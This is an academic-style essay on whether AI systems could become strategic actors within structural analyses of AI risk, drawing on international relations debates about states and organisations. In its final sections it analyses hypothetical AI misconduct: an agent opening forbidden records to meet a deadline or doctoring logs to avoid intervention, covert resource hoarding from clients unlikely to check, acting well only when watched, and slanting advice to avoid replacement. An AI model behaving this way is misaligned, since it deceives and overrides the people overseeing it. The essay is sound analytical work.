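# AI systems as strategic actors in structural analyses of AI risk

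## The structural view of AI risk and its assumption that only people act

Structural analyses of AI risk examine how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the circumstances in which governments, companies and other organisations make decisions, and how those circumstances in turn affect the way people build and use AI. They draw heavily on strategic studies and international relations, the academic fields that cover war, deterrence and dealings between states. A typical question is whether AI that is good at locating submarines would make nuclear war more likely, even if the software worked perfectly and nobody wanted a war.

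Structural analysts usually treat AI as an instrument whose effects they can explain by the goals of the people or organisations that use it. Some researchers think that future AI systems may instead pursue their own goals and anticipate how others will respond. Such a system would be a strategic actor, meaning that analysts would have to include its goals and its expectations about others to predict how an interaction will turn out. How much of structural analysis would still hold if AI systems became strategic actors depends partly on its assumptions about who makes decisions.

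### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, most people who wrote about AI policy divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that somebody used AI unethically, for example by making fake video to disrupt an election. An accident meant that an AI system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then focus on that step too, with ethical guidelines, limits on access, punishment or more reliable software. The chain is often much longer, so there are more opportunities to intervene.

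Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective. Analysts who adopt it study how a technology and its often competitive setting shape each other, and how that setting can push even well-meaning, competent decision-makers into risky choices. They ask whether the technology makes defensive preparations look offensive, forces a trade-off between safety and performance, or makes a competition look winner-take-all.

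The name comes from a distinction that social scientists draw between structure and agency. Agency is what particular people or organisations choose to do, and structure is the environment and incentives within which they choose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe turned the distinction into a counterfactual test of whether the risk would have fallen much if one agent, meaning anyone who makes choices, had behaved differently. People who think in terms of misuse expect the risk to fall a lot if a malicious person loses their motive or access, and people who think in terms of accidents expect the same if an engineer is more patient or careful. The structural perspective starts from the claim that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

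They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) later explained why in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Many different people might set off the avalanche, and a policy aimed at individuals has to stop every one of them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main historical example is the European railways before 1914. Armies depended on interlocking railway schedules, so governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On a prominent reading, this contributed to the outbreak and scope of the First World War, which many scholars attribute largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. A more cautious general in one country would have faced the same timetables and the same fear that the neighbours would be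 ready first. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case only to show that a technology can do harm indirectly.

### Influence in both directions

The structural perspective covers both how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI. The clearest example of the first is nuclear deterrence, which depends on secure second-strike forces that let each state retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI that processes data from many sensors might let a state track missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe from attack. A state that feared for its forces would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. The fighting might involve no AI, but AI would still have raised the risk of war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

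International relations scholars call the underlying pattern a security dilemma, in which steps that one party takes to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond. In the cyber version, states feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis starts, and that pressure grows if AI strengthens attackers more than defenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also saw structural mechanisms outside security, such as AI giving large firms increasing returns to scale and so favouring monopoly.

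Structure also influences AI, and their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They did so because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

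The crash does not pass the counterfactual test cleanly. If those engineers had left the brake enabled, the victim would probably have lived, so a change in the behaviour of a few people would have been enough here. The case does support a claim about the level of risk over time: another team under the same career and market pressures would have had the same reason to make the same tradeoff. That is plausible, but one crash cannot show how often this happens.

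Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can relieve such pressures by setting rules and assigning liability. Between countries this is much harder because no authority above states can enforce agreements, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would accept that risk, but only if its adversaries adopted the weapons first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not think the problem hopeless, and pointed to the Montreal Protocol and, for as long as it lasted, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as cases where states found a common interest in restraint.

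### Narrower and wider uses of the term

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote mostly of a structural perspective on AI risk. Others soon treated "structural risk" as a third kind of risk alongside accident and misuse, as in the legal paper *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Clarke and Whittlestone disagreed, arguing that if structure is a way of looking at any risk, it makes no sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural. One can instead ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures.

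They did keep two loose groups, "AI risks with structural causes" and "non-AI risks" that AI partly causes, which match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions. Both groups overlap with the older labels. The Uber crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives, and researchers may release a language model to build their reputations, only for others to use it to spread misinformation. A commenter objected that Uber's engineers had decided to put appearance above safety, which is hardly an accident. Clarke largely agreed and added that the vocabulary now seemed to him mostly a confusing abstraction. In his later view, things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and the main thing is to keep all three in mind.

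Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, instead widens the term. He defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a larger social and technical system, including reciprocal chains of events, incentives and asymmetries of power. He adds a third group, harmful feedback loops, to Clarke's two. In an AI race, for example, firms cut corners on safety to stay ahead, governments invest more because they fear falling behind, and each reaction strengthens the other. Kilian argues that trust, power and incentives drive such loops, and traces them from individuals through companies and states to the whole world. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, also draws on the study of complex systems, and complains that people worry about over-reliance on a powerful AI system but neglect the chain of events that made them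 dependent on it.

The wider definition captures loops that a list of separate causes would miss. But Kilian holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and a label that fits nearly every risk does little to distinguish them. Clarke and Whittlestone's usage also fits every risk, but they gave up using it to sort or count risks.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, defines structural risks more exactly. It divides the dangers of highly capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms "that no human or AI intends", which build up slowly enough that in principle there is time to counteract them. They arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls,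 would not have prevented them. This is the 2019 test with AI systems added to the things one might change.

### Who makes the decisions

In all of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, a person, firm or state makes the risky choice. Governments and general staffs ordered mobilisation, nuclear powers would decide whether to escalate, Uber's engineers switched off the brake, and defence officials weigh autonomous weapons against safety. AI changes what these actors can do and what they fear, but it makes no decisions that the analysis has to explain.

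More recent work in the same spirit keeps this assumption. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses an analogy with three earlier technological disasters to explain how the organisations that build AI could drift toward disaster without negligence or malice, and it considers drift only in organisations. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, the competitors in an AI race are "AI developers or state-like actors". These are reasonable descriptions of AI development so far, since firms and governments do decide what to build and when to release it.

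The assumption is harder to notice when an author discusses an AI system that resists people. Kilian opens with a 2023 story about a simulated US Air Force drone that attacked its operator because the operator kept it from destroying its targets. The Air Force said the next day that the story was only a thought experiment. Kilian uses it as an example of technical failure, an event at the end of a causal chain, and moves on to the forces behind it. He does call AI an "embedded agent" within a larger system, but he places trust, power and incentives only at the levels of individuals, organisations, states and the world, with no level for AI systems that have incentives of their own.

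Clarke and Whittlestone come closer to treating AI systems as actors. In some of the risks they trace to structural causes, competition leads people to hand increasing control to advanced AI systems, because that is the only way to keep up economically and militarily. Competition explains why people hand over control. What the systems then do with it, and whether they would bargain, hide or fight to keep it, needs a separate explanation.

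Shah and colleagues classify AI systems that act against people's wishes as misaligned. The term usually means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. They define it more broadly, as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, where "knowingly" means that one could in principle predict the harm from something in the system or its training. A loan-scoring program with a learned bias against a minority therefore counts as misaligned, although it is far from being a strategic actor, since it has no plans and no expectations about what anyone else will do. At the other extreme, their definition covers a system that pursues a long-term goal, knows that people would object, and deliberately disempowers them to reach it.

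Shah and colleagues group dangers by the measures that would counter them, so it makes sense to separate an AI adversary from bad incentives. They also say that the areas overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures. Structural risk can involve AI systems as long as none of them intends the harm. An AI system that does intend it comes under misalignment, where the remedies are better training and monitoring by its developer. This division leaves a gap, because neither category leads an analyst to ask how rival states would behave toward an AI system with its own aims, or how that system would behave toward them.

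Work on national security shows a similar separation. Jim Mitre of RAND, a US research organisation, told a Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks, poses five hard problems. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes one of them as the possibility that such a system might become "an independent actor on the global stage", and lists shifts in the balance of power and instability among racing nations as separate problems. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, names two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. People must be able to coexist with AI while keeping meaningful agency, and there must be enough stability among competing actors to make that possible. The paper calls these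 conditions interdependent. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that one can analyse the competition first and add the AI systems afterwards.

### A cyber race in which the AI system picks the target

Suppose two rival states each use an AI system to search foreign networks for weaknesses. Officials in the first state fear that the second is already inside their air-defence network, so they order their system to break into the second state's. This is an ordinary security dilemma. The AI system is an instrument, and one can explain the intrusion without mentioning any goals the system might have. Any officials who replaced these ones would face the same fear, so the useful remedies are better defences or an agreement between the two governments.

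In a variant of this case, the first state's system breaks into a cloud-computing company in the second state without being instructed to. It does so because more computing power would help it reach an unintended goal that it picked up in training. The second government traces the intrusion to its rival and prepares to retaliate. Structural analysis still explains a good deal, since competition may be why the first state deployed the system early and tested it little. But no official weighed the value of the target against the danger of retaliation, and a complete account of what both governments want would not have predicted the intrusion.

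The counterfactual test does not classify this case cleanly. Replacing the officials after deployment would not have changed the choice of target, but changing the system's goals would have prevented this intrusion, which makes it look like an accident. Yet if the race pushes both states to deploy systems of this kind, fixing one system leaves much of the danger in place. The case has structural origins, but its details depend on the system's own goals.

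Much then turns on whether the system responds to the other parties. If it would have attacked the same company whatever anyone else did, an analyst could treat it as a hazard, rather like a dam that might fail, and the older approach would need little amendment. It is different if the system chose that company because the second state was unlikely to notice, or if it behaves well while its operators are watching. In that case its conduct depends on what it expects the governments to do, and a model of the race that includes only the governments leaves out one of the parties. (What more it would take to call the system a strategic actor is a further matter.)

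There is some evidence that the attacker's identity would matter to the people who have to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US national security officials after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that if an AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. A role-playing exercise cannot show that AI systems will behave like this, but it does suggest that officials would want to know whether they were dealing with another government's instrument or a separate party.

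In the cyber race, a threat from the second state gives its rival's leaders a reason to restrain their AI system, if they still can. If they cannot, the threat targets people who no longer control the outcome, and the second state would need some way to deter the system, bargain with it or disable it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not have to ask whether deterrence and bargaining would work on an AI system, because all the parties in their examples were people or organisations of people.

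## How international relations decides who counts as an actor

International relations scholars have long treated some non-human entities as actors. They write that a state wants territory, fears a neighbour or has misjudged a crisis, and they build theories of war on such statements. They have no agreed test for what counts as an actor, but they have debated whether states and international organisations really are actors, and those debates contain most of what is needed to ask the same question about an AI system.

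### The state as a single rational chooser

The usual model of a state comes from economics. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, lists four properties of a rational actor. It has a single identity that persists over time and beliefs about its environment. Its desires are transitive, meaning that if it prefers peace to stalemate and stalemate to war, it also prefers peace to war. It also chooses rationally, which usually means picking the option with the best expected result, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

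Treating a state as a single decision-maker is a modelling convenience, and no government fits the description closely. Cabinets split, ministries compete for money and leaders change their minds. But an analyst who wants to know whether a state will attack its neighbour can compare what the state would gain and lose by attacking, without reconstructing every cabinet argument. This works well enough when those arguments would not change the answer. Structural realists, who follow Kenneth Waltz in explaining war by the distribution of power among states under anarchy, take this simplification furthest. According to Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, an assessment of a book on AI and international relations theories, they regard unitary states as the "nearly exclusive" actors.

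Wendt, who uses "actor" and "person" interchangeably, reports that most scholars who treat states as persons do not defend the idea when asked whether states really are persons. They answer that states only behave as if they were, and that "the state" is shorthand for what many individuals do and say. Even the realist Robert Gilpin wrote that "the state does not really exist".

On this "as if" view, a state counts as an actor because analysts predict its behaviour well by pretending that it has beliefs and desires. An AI system should then count whenever the same pretence works equally well. Someone who holds this view of states cannot exclude AI systems on the ground that they do not really want anything.

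### Wendt's defence of state personhood

Wendt thought the practice of treating states as actors deserved a better defence, and expanded on his earlier claim that "states are people too". He argued that if talk about states were only loose talk about individuals, scholars should have found a more precise vocabulary by now. He also borrowed a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system really has intentions if one can predict its behaviour reliably and in great detail by assuming that it has beliefs and desires.

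A sceptic can reply that successful prediction only shows that the fiction is a good one. Wendt's stronger argument is that one often cannot restate what a state intends in terms of what its members intend, because a group can adopt an aim that none of its members holds. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls one version of this problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose three ministers agree to go to war only if the threat is serious, the army is ready and the allies will help, and they vote on each condition separately. One minister doubts the threat, another doubts the army and the third doubts the allies. Each condition passes two to one, so the government goes to war, though every minister, judging alone, would have stayed at peace.

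State intentions can also outlast the people who first held them, and states do things, such as fighting a modern war, that require more knowledge than any one person has. Wendt concludes that a state's intentions depend on its members but do not reduce to them. Two states whose members had identical intentions would intend the same things, but a state can keep an intention even after all its members have been replaced.

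All this makes states actors in a fairly thin sense. Wendt looks for three marks of a full person: intentions, life as an organism, and consciousness, meaning first-person experience. He argues that states have the first. If everything is ultimately physical, as scientists usually assume, he thinks states could at most be organisms in the way a beehive is, and could not be conscious. He later worried that, without an account of collective consciousness, his theory allowed only "an impoverished and truncated" kind of person (quoted in Erskine 2024, *AI and the future of IR*). Erskine treats this worry as a symptom of judging states by how closely they resemble human beings. Other critics thought he had already claimed too much. A reply to his article, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), expresses doubt that any state is ever, in practice, the perfect corporate agent he describes.

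Consciousness matters little for predicting what states do. Wendt points out that the rational-actor model requires neither life nor consciousness, and that it applies to animals and machines as well as people. He thought machines were unlikely ever to have feelings, but on his account an intelligent machine without feelings would have roughly the same status as a state, short of full personhood but possibly still an actor.

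Wendt also distinguishes something's capacities from the status others give it. Medieval European courts put animals on trial, which made them legal persons although they did not understand the proceedings. Taiwan controls its territory but lacks general recognition as a state, while Somalia, which Wendt cited in 2004 as a failed state, was recognized but did not control its territory. By the same logic, a government's decision to grant or refuse an AI system legal personhood would not determine whether the system is a strategic actor.

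### International organisations as instruments or actors

International organisations are the closest precedent for AI systems. States create a body such as the World Bank or the United Nations (UN), write its mission, pay for it and can in principle close it. Neorealists and neoliberals disagreed about how far such bodies could help states cooperate under anarchy, but both treated them as instruments of states. They followed economists' explanation of why firms exist, which is that organisations supply missing information and make bargains easier to reach. On this view, states would abandon an organisation that stopped serving them.

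In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore objected that people who treated these organizations as passive mechanisms had no way to test that assumption, since a theory that rules out independent goals from the start gives its users no reason to look for them. They reported that none of the detailed case studies they had found supported the assumption. Researchers who studied the European Union found its officials playing independent roles. Others found that the World Bank had its own culture and agenda, and that the UN's peacekeeping agenda frequently led to conflict with member states.

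It is harder to show that an organisation's own goals explain a particular outcome. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, used to treat sending refugees home as one of three possible solutions to a crisis, acceptable only if the return was safe and voluntary. According to many commentators, it steadily relaxed these conditions after 1980, and involuntary returns became more frequent. Barnett and Finnemore suggest that staff may have come to accept one exception after another as normal. But they also describe regional bureaus that were more willing to risk returning refugees if this satisfied member states, so some of the change may reflect what governments wanted. The political scientist Robert Keohane made the general point to them that international organisations often adopt policies because they are weak and lack autonomy. Bad results, or results at odds with an organisation's mission, are therefore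 poor evidence that it has become an actor.

Their better argument, which follows the sociologist Max Weber, is that bureaucracies have power because people defer to impersonal rules that seem legitimate, and because bureaucracies control expertise that politicians lack. UN officials worked hard to show that peacekeepers were not the instrument of any great power, because their influence depended on being seen as independent. The World Bank's influence on development policy was far out of proportion to its share of aid money, since for decades it employed many of the leading experts. UNHCR's definition of a refugee strongly influences who receives refugee status. Each organisation gets part of its support from somewhere other than the states that created it.

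Barnett and Finnemore also considered principal-agent analysis, which economists use to study delegation. It allows agents to have their own interests, but the analyst must specify those interests in advance. This is easy for a lawyer, who has interests before taking on a client, but an international organisation receives its mission from the states that create it, so it is unclear where separate preferences would come from. Students of American bureaucracy had proposed that officials want larger budgets and more turf, yet many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed the recent expansion of their own organisations. Barnett and Finnemore thought that analysts have to study an organisation's professional norms and daily work to find out what it wants. AI systems raise the same difficulty because their developers also write their mission, and it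 would be a mistake to assume either that a system simply shares that mission or that it must want power.

"Autonomy" in this debate came to mean more than influence. Neoliberals already accepted that international organisations change outcomes, for instance by controlling information. In Barnett and Finnemore's stronger sense, an autonomous organisation also has purposes that one cannot derive from those of its members, and some authority of its own to pursue them. It can have both even when states constrain it and sometimes dictate what it does. In military use, by contrast, an autonomous weapon is one that works without an operator. Erskine's example is Phalanx, a naval system that can search for, track and attack targets by itself, and whose behaviour one can predict without attributing purposes to it.

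Erskine reports that more and more scholars have since accepted international organisations as independent actors, although few explain how or when an organisation becomes one.

### Firms and armed groups

Wendt gives a partial answer based on how a group makes decisions. He says states, multinational companies and most non-governmental organisations have a central authority that can bind their members. Other groups, such as a poetry-reading group or, he suggests, some terrorist groups, share a goal but make decisions in a decentralised way. He regards international organisations and the EU as mixed cases and therefore less capable of agency, a more cautious view than Barnett and Finnemore's.

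By this reasoning, a rebel army whose commanders can order a ceasefire and expect fighters to obey is more of an actor than a network in which every cell decides for itself. The difference matters in negotiations, because a government needs someone who can keep a promise on the group's behalf. Legal status matters little, and large firms also qualify without territory or sovereignty. Arsenault notes that the technology companies behind the most advanced AI are increasingly important in world politics.

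Even a hierarchy may be divided. UNHCR's protection officers insisted on refugees' legal rights when its regional bureaus were willing to compromise, and Barnett and Finnemore accept that one organisation may contain several agendas. An analyst can still treat such an organisation as one party for some purposes, as long as it eventually settles on a policy and its divisions carry that policy out.

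### Erskine's four criticisms

Erskine makes four criticisms of how the discipline theorises agency. First, its prominent theories model states on an idealised human being who is independent, unitary and perfectly rational, which misrepresents both people and states. Second, most scholars who treat states as agents barely defend the idea, and those who do defend it tend to slip back into likening states to human beings. Third, many of them refuse to count intergovernmental organisations with arguably comparable capacities as actors. Finally, they ignore the moral implications of treating states as agents, even though an entity that can deliberate and choose may also bear responsibility for what it does.

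The inconsistency over international organisations is the most relevant to AI. Scholars dismissed those organisations as actors largely because states had created them to serve a purpose. But being created for a purpose does not settle how an organisation, or a piece of software, behaves afterwards.

Erskine also remarks in passing that AI comes closer to the discipline's purely rational actor than the states and people the model was meant to represent. This is plausible for some systems. A chess program ranks results consistently, keeps track of the board and picks the move with the best expected result. But it is not a party to anything beyond the game, and its programmers gave it its purpose there. States count as parties even though they are often less consistent, so resemblance to the rational model cannot be the main test of who counts as an actor. Erskine held in 2024 that AI systems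 were still tools, though her concern was with moral responsibility.

### Why making a difference is not enough

Bode, in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, finds that scholars of strategy usually treat technology either as a neutral tool that states use for their own ends or as a force that develops by its own logic and to which states can only adapt. A state could not bargain with either, so these scholars have rarely needed a test for whether a machine counts as an actor.

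Actor-network theory, an approach to the study of technology associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, goes to the other extreme. Slavina (2025), in *AI as a Political Artefact*, uses its term "actant" for any participant, human or not, whose presence makes a difference to a course of action. The term helps analysts notice influences that nobody on the scene chose. A cash machine works only for customers who can see the screen, read it and remember a code, so its design excludes other people without any decision by the bank's staff that day. Similarly, the error rates that designers accept in a military decision-support system affect which threats officers see before they start to deliberate.

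But by this definition, the railway timetables of 1914 and the disabled brake in Uber's car were also actants. Nobody could threaten or mislead a timetable. Generals had to plan around the timetables but did not have to consider how the timetables would respond.

Slavina recognises a related limit in actor-network theory, whose proponents describe action as an effect of the links between people and things and have little vocabulary for reflection, values or choice. Suppose a military command and a diplomatic agency have the same decision-support system, but the command stresses speed and the agency stresses accountability. Actor-network theorists can describe both arrangements, but explaining why they differ requires knowing what each organisation values. A government trying to deter or bargain with someone also needs to know what the other side values.

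Ryan Kiggins, a scholar whom Slavina quotes, suggests a somewhat narrower usage, in which "agent" covers states, non-state bodies and inanimate objects that can affect decisions and take part in them. A decision-support program with no goals would still qualify.

### Criteria for an actor

A usable test has to exclude the timetable and the cash machine without excluding states. It cannot require life, consciousness or perfect rationality, which states lack, or formal recognition, which many armed groups lack. The debates over states and organisations support five criteria, and an entity may meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

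1. It has goals that one cannot derive from the goals of those who created it or use it.
2. It has beliefs about its surroundings, including what other parties are likely to do.
3. It chooses between courses of action in the light of those goals and beliefs, consistently enough that others can predict its behaviour by reasoning about them.
4. It holds together as one party, so that its decisions commit its parts and its identity survives when those parts change.
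5. It can carry out its decisions, using resources or support that its creators do not wholly control.

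## What would make an AI system a strategic actor

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, focuses on AI systems rather than states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he asks when a conflict between people and AI could turn violent. He considers only systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power.

An instrument can look much like a strategic actor to the people it threatens. Suppose a hostile government builds an AI system to disable its neighbour's power grid. The neighbour faces a capable machine that plans against it, but the government's aims explain the attack, and the government can call it off. A fourth condition is therefore needed to tell strategic actors from instruments: no principal's instructions explain the system's conduct. A principal is a party that delegates a task, such as a user, an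 employer or a state.

### Four conditions

Goldstein expects AI systems to have goals because companies want systems that can do most economically valuable work, which means pursuing objectives over many steps. Programs that learn by trial and error already chain actions into long plans to win games. He expects conflict because such systems acquire their goals in training, and it is hard to define a reward that matches exactly what the developers want. Even a goal that fits the developers' intentions in training may lead to behavior they did not intend in new surroundings. Goldstein also mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that soon began to produce racist and sexist tweets, but this is weaker evidence, since unwanted output need not come from an unwanted goal.

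An actor need only have goals that could conflict with those of others, although actual conflict matters for a theory of war. Allies with identical war aims are still separate actors, because either may leave the alliance if its aims change.

Goldstein defines strategic reasoning as the ability to anticipate other agents' decisions and use those predictions in one's own plans. It draws on planning, understanding what others believe and want, awareness of one's own situation, and deception.

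Goldstein considers only AI systems within a wide middle range of power. Systems much weaker than people could have hostile goals without posing much danger. If systems were far stronger than people, models of strategic conflict would stop being useful because the systems would lose almost nothing by fighting, just as people lose almost nothing by stepping on an anthill without bargaining with the ants. Systems in the middle range could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism, and would face difficult choices about how to deal with people.

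This range seems too narrow for a definition of an actor. A small state that controls an important strait has far less power than the large states whose ships pass through it, but those states still have to consider what it will do. Likewise, to count as an actor, an AI system needs only enough power over the matter at hand that others do better by anticipating its choices. At the upper end, people might have nothing to bargain with, but they would have even more reason to ask what the system wanted.

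The fourth condition corresponds to the first of the five criteria for states and organisations, that an actor's goals do not derive from those of its creators or users. "Instructions" has to include the purpose behind them. If an employee who is asked to book a cheap flight picks one with a long stopover, the request explains the choice, even though it didn't mention stopovers. The four conditions leave out one criterion, that an actor is a single, unified party, which raises separate problems for software that can run in thousands of copies.

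### The predictive test

Nobody can yet reliably read an AI system's goals off its internal workings. The test that Wendt borrowed from Dennett avoids this difficulty. Dennett set out the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later called it the intentional stance, which he contrasted with the physical and design stances. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his essays in the London Review of Books, illustrates all three. People take a physical stance toward the weather when they expect it to obey the laws of physics. They take a design stance toward a computer when they expect it to do what it was built to do. When they take the intentional stance, they assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. For example, one can predict what a commuter will do when the railway cancels her train just by assuming that she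 wants to get to work and has seen the departure board.

But this works on almost anything. Dennett was willing to apply it to a thermostat, which on this description closes a switch because it wants the room warmer and thinks that closing the switch will help. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a "unity condition" for when such talk is worthwhile. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food picks out what they have in common and makes new predictions possible. In a thermostat, a single mechanism covers every case, so saying what it wants adds nothing.

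In structural analysis, an entity has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. For an AI system, the alternatives include an engineer's account of how the program works, a habit picked up in training, and the user's instructions. The analyst also has to name the goal in advance and test whether it predicts behaviour in new situations. A good fit to past behaviour proves little, because almost any behaviour fits some goal (a stone's behaviour fits the goal of staying where it is).

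Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief: that having a belief is an inner fact, like having a virus, and that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style. A government deciding whether a threat will deter an AI system can mostly ignore this dispute, because it only needs to predict what the system will do. But it cannot ignore the system's internal workings altogether, because a system that wants to please its operators and one that wants to avoid being shut down may behave identically while the operators are watching. Researchers could tell the two apart only by finding a situation in which the goals lead to different actions, or by learning more about the mechanism behind the behaviour.

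### Five cases

The table applies the conditions to five cases, some of them simplified. The reasons matter more than the entries, since slightly different examples would change several entries.

| Case | Do goals predict it best? | Does it reason strategically? | How much power? | Does its conduct go beyond instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Almost none | No |
| Soviet "dead hand" | No | No | Enormous | No |
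| Trading algorithm | Yes, in its market | Yes, in its market | Some, in its market | No |
| Agent that breaks a rule to finish its task | Yes, during the task | Only if it allows for others' reactions | Depends on its access | Partly |
| AI that seeks resources across tasks | Yes | Yes, if it allows for others' reactions | Grows if it succeeds | Yes |

The thermostat meets none of the criteria, and its owner's setting explains whatever it does. The "dead hand", a Soviet launch system also known as Perimeter, is a more interesting case. It was meant to ensure retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, once officials activated it in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no answer, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker.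 Some accounts describe a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union probably never put one into service.

Even the automatic version would not have been a strategic actor. It could have destroyed cities after everyone who ordered its construction was dead, but their earlier instructions would still have fully explained the launch. American planners had good reason to take such a system into account, much as generals in 1914 had to plan around railway timetables, but the system had no expectations about American planners. It could not have suspected that someone was tricking its sensors. Soviet leaders did the strategic reasoning in advance, and the machine was useful to them partly because it could not reconsider.

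A trading algorithm anticipates how other traders will react. It may split a large purchase into small orders because they would raise their prices if they saw the whole purchase. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists financial trades among the tasks AI systems now carry out with little human involvement. A rival trader may well predict the algorithm best by assuming that it seeks profit. But the firm that runs it seeks the same profit, so the rival can model either one and reach the same prediction.

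Two firms' pricing algorithms might each learn that undercutting the other is unprofitable, so prices stay high. Neither firm asked for this, and competition authorities might object, but the result is still predictable from the goal each firm set. The algorithms therefore remain instruments, and their surprising conduct is not enough to meet the fourth condition.

An agent that breaks a rule is harder to classify. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a database by morning and forbids it to open customer records. The agent opens them because that is the fastest way to finish. The deadline helps explain the violation, but the company's wishes do not explain why the agent put the deadline above the rule, since its managers would rather have missed the deadline. The agent's own priorities therefore explain part of its conduct, but only within this task, and the conduct should stop if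 the company cancels the task. Anyone harmed can still usefully complain to the company, as a customer can complain to a firm whose salesman lied to meet his quota.

That would change if the agent altered the log because it expected an engineer to read it and intervene, or if it kept working after the company cancelled the task. In the first case, it would be reasoning about its principal as a party with opposing wishes. In the second, it would be pursuing a task that nobody was instructing it to do.

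The last system does bookkeeping for one client, writes software for another and does research for a third. In each job it acquires more computing power and access than the work requires, by whatever means are available, such as an unused account, a generous budget or a password left in a file. No client's instructions explain this pattern, but the assumption that the system wants resources does, and it also lets us predict what the system will do for the next client. The case therefore meets the unity condition in much the same way as the hungry animal does. If the system takes more only from clients who are unlikely to check, it also reasons strategically.

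Goldstein gives a reason to expect such conduct. More power, autonomy and resources will help an AI system achieve whatever goal it has, an idea AI researchers call instrumental convergence. But the system may not judge the resources worth the trouble of collecting, especially if it has a small task and a deadline. A system that does collect spare computing power may be doing so out of habit, because it often helped in training. Researchers could test this by giving the system a task in which extra resources are useless or attract unwelcome attention. A system acting out of habit would probably still collect them, while one that wanted them for a purpose should leave them alone.

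### Which conditions come in degrees

The criteria for a strategic actor are all matters of degree to some extent. Attributing a goal to a system can improve predictions of its behavior a little or a lot, and two parties' goals can conflict on one issue and coincide on the rest. A system's power depends on its opponent and setting, and its instructions may explain nearly everything it does or very little. Strategic reasoning varies in depth, since some planners look one move ahead and others several, and in breadth, since a trading algorithm anticipates traders but not regulators. It also has a fairly sharp lower limit, because a system must choose at least some actions based on what it expects others to do next. The dead hand, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, did not meet this requirement because it would only have reacted to what others had already done.

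The same AI system can therefore be a strategic actor in one interaction and a tool in another. Suppose a foreign ministry uses a system that follows instructions faithfully in thousands of translations and trade analyses, but slants its advice whenever a proposal would lead to its replacement. An analyst could leave the system out of a model of the trade talks but would have to include it in a model of negotiations over limits on AI.

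### Consciousness, moral agency and legal status

None of the four conditions requires consciousness. Erskine does not require it even for moral agency. She treats suffering as relevant to whether something is a moral patient, meaning a being to whom others owe duties. People can be quick to see suffering in machines. Erskine describes the test of a mine-clearing robot, modelled on a stick insect, that lost a limb with each mine and dragged itself on until it had one leg left. The colonel ordered a halt and called the test inhumane. His sympathy, misplaced or not, had no bearing on whether an enemy would need to outguess the robot.

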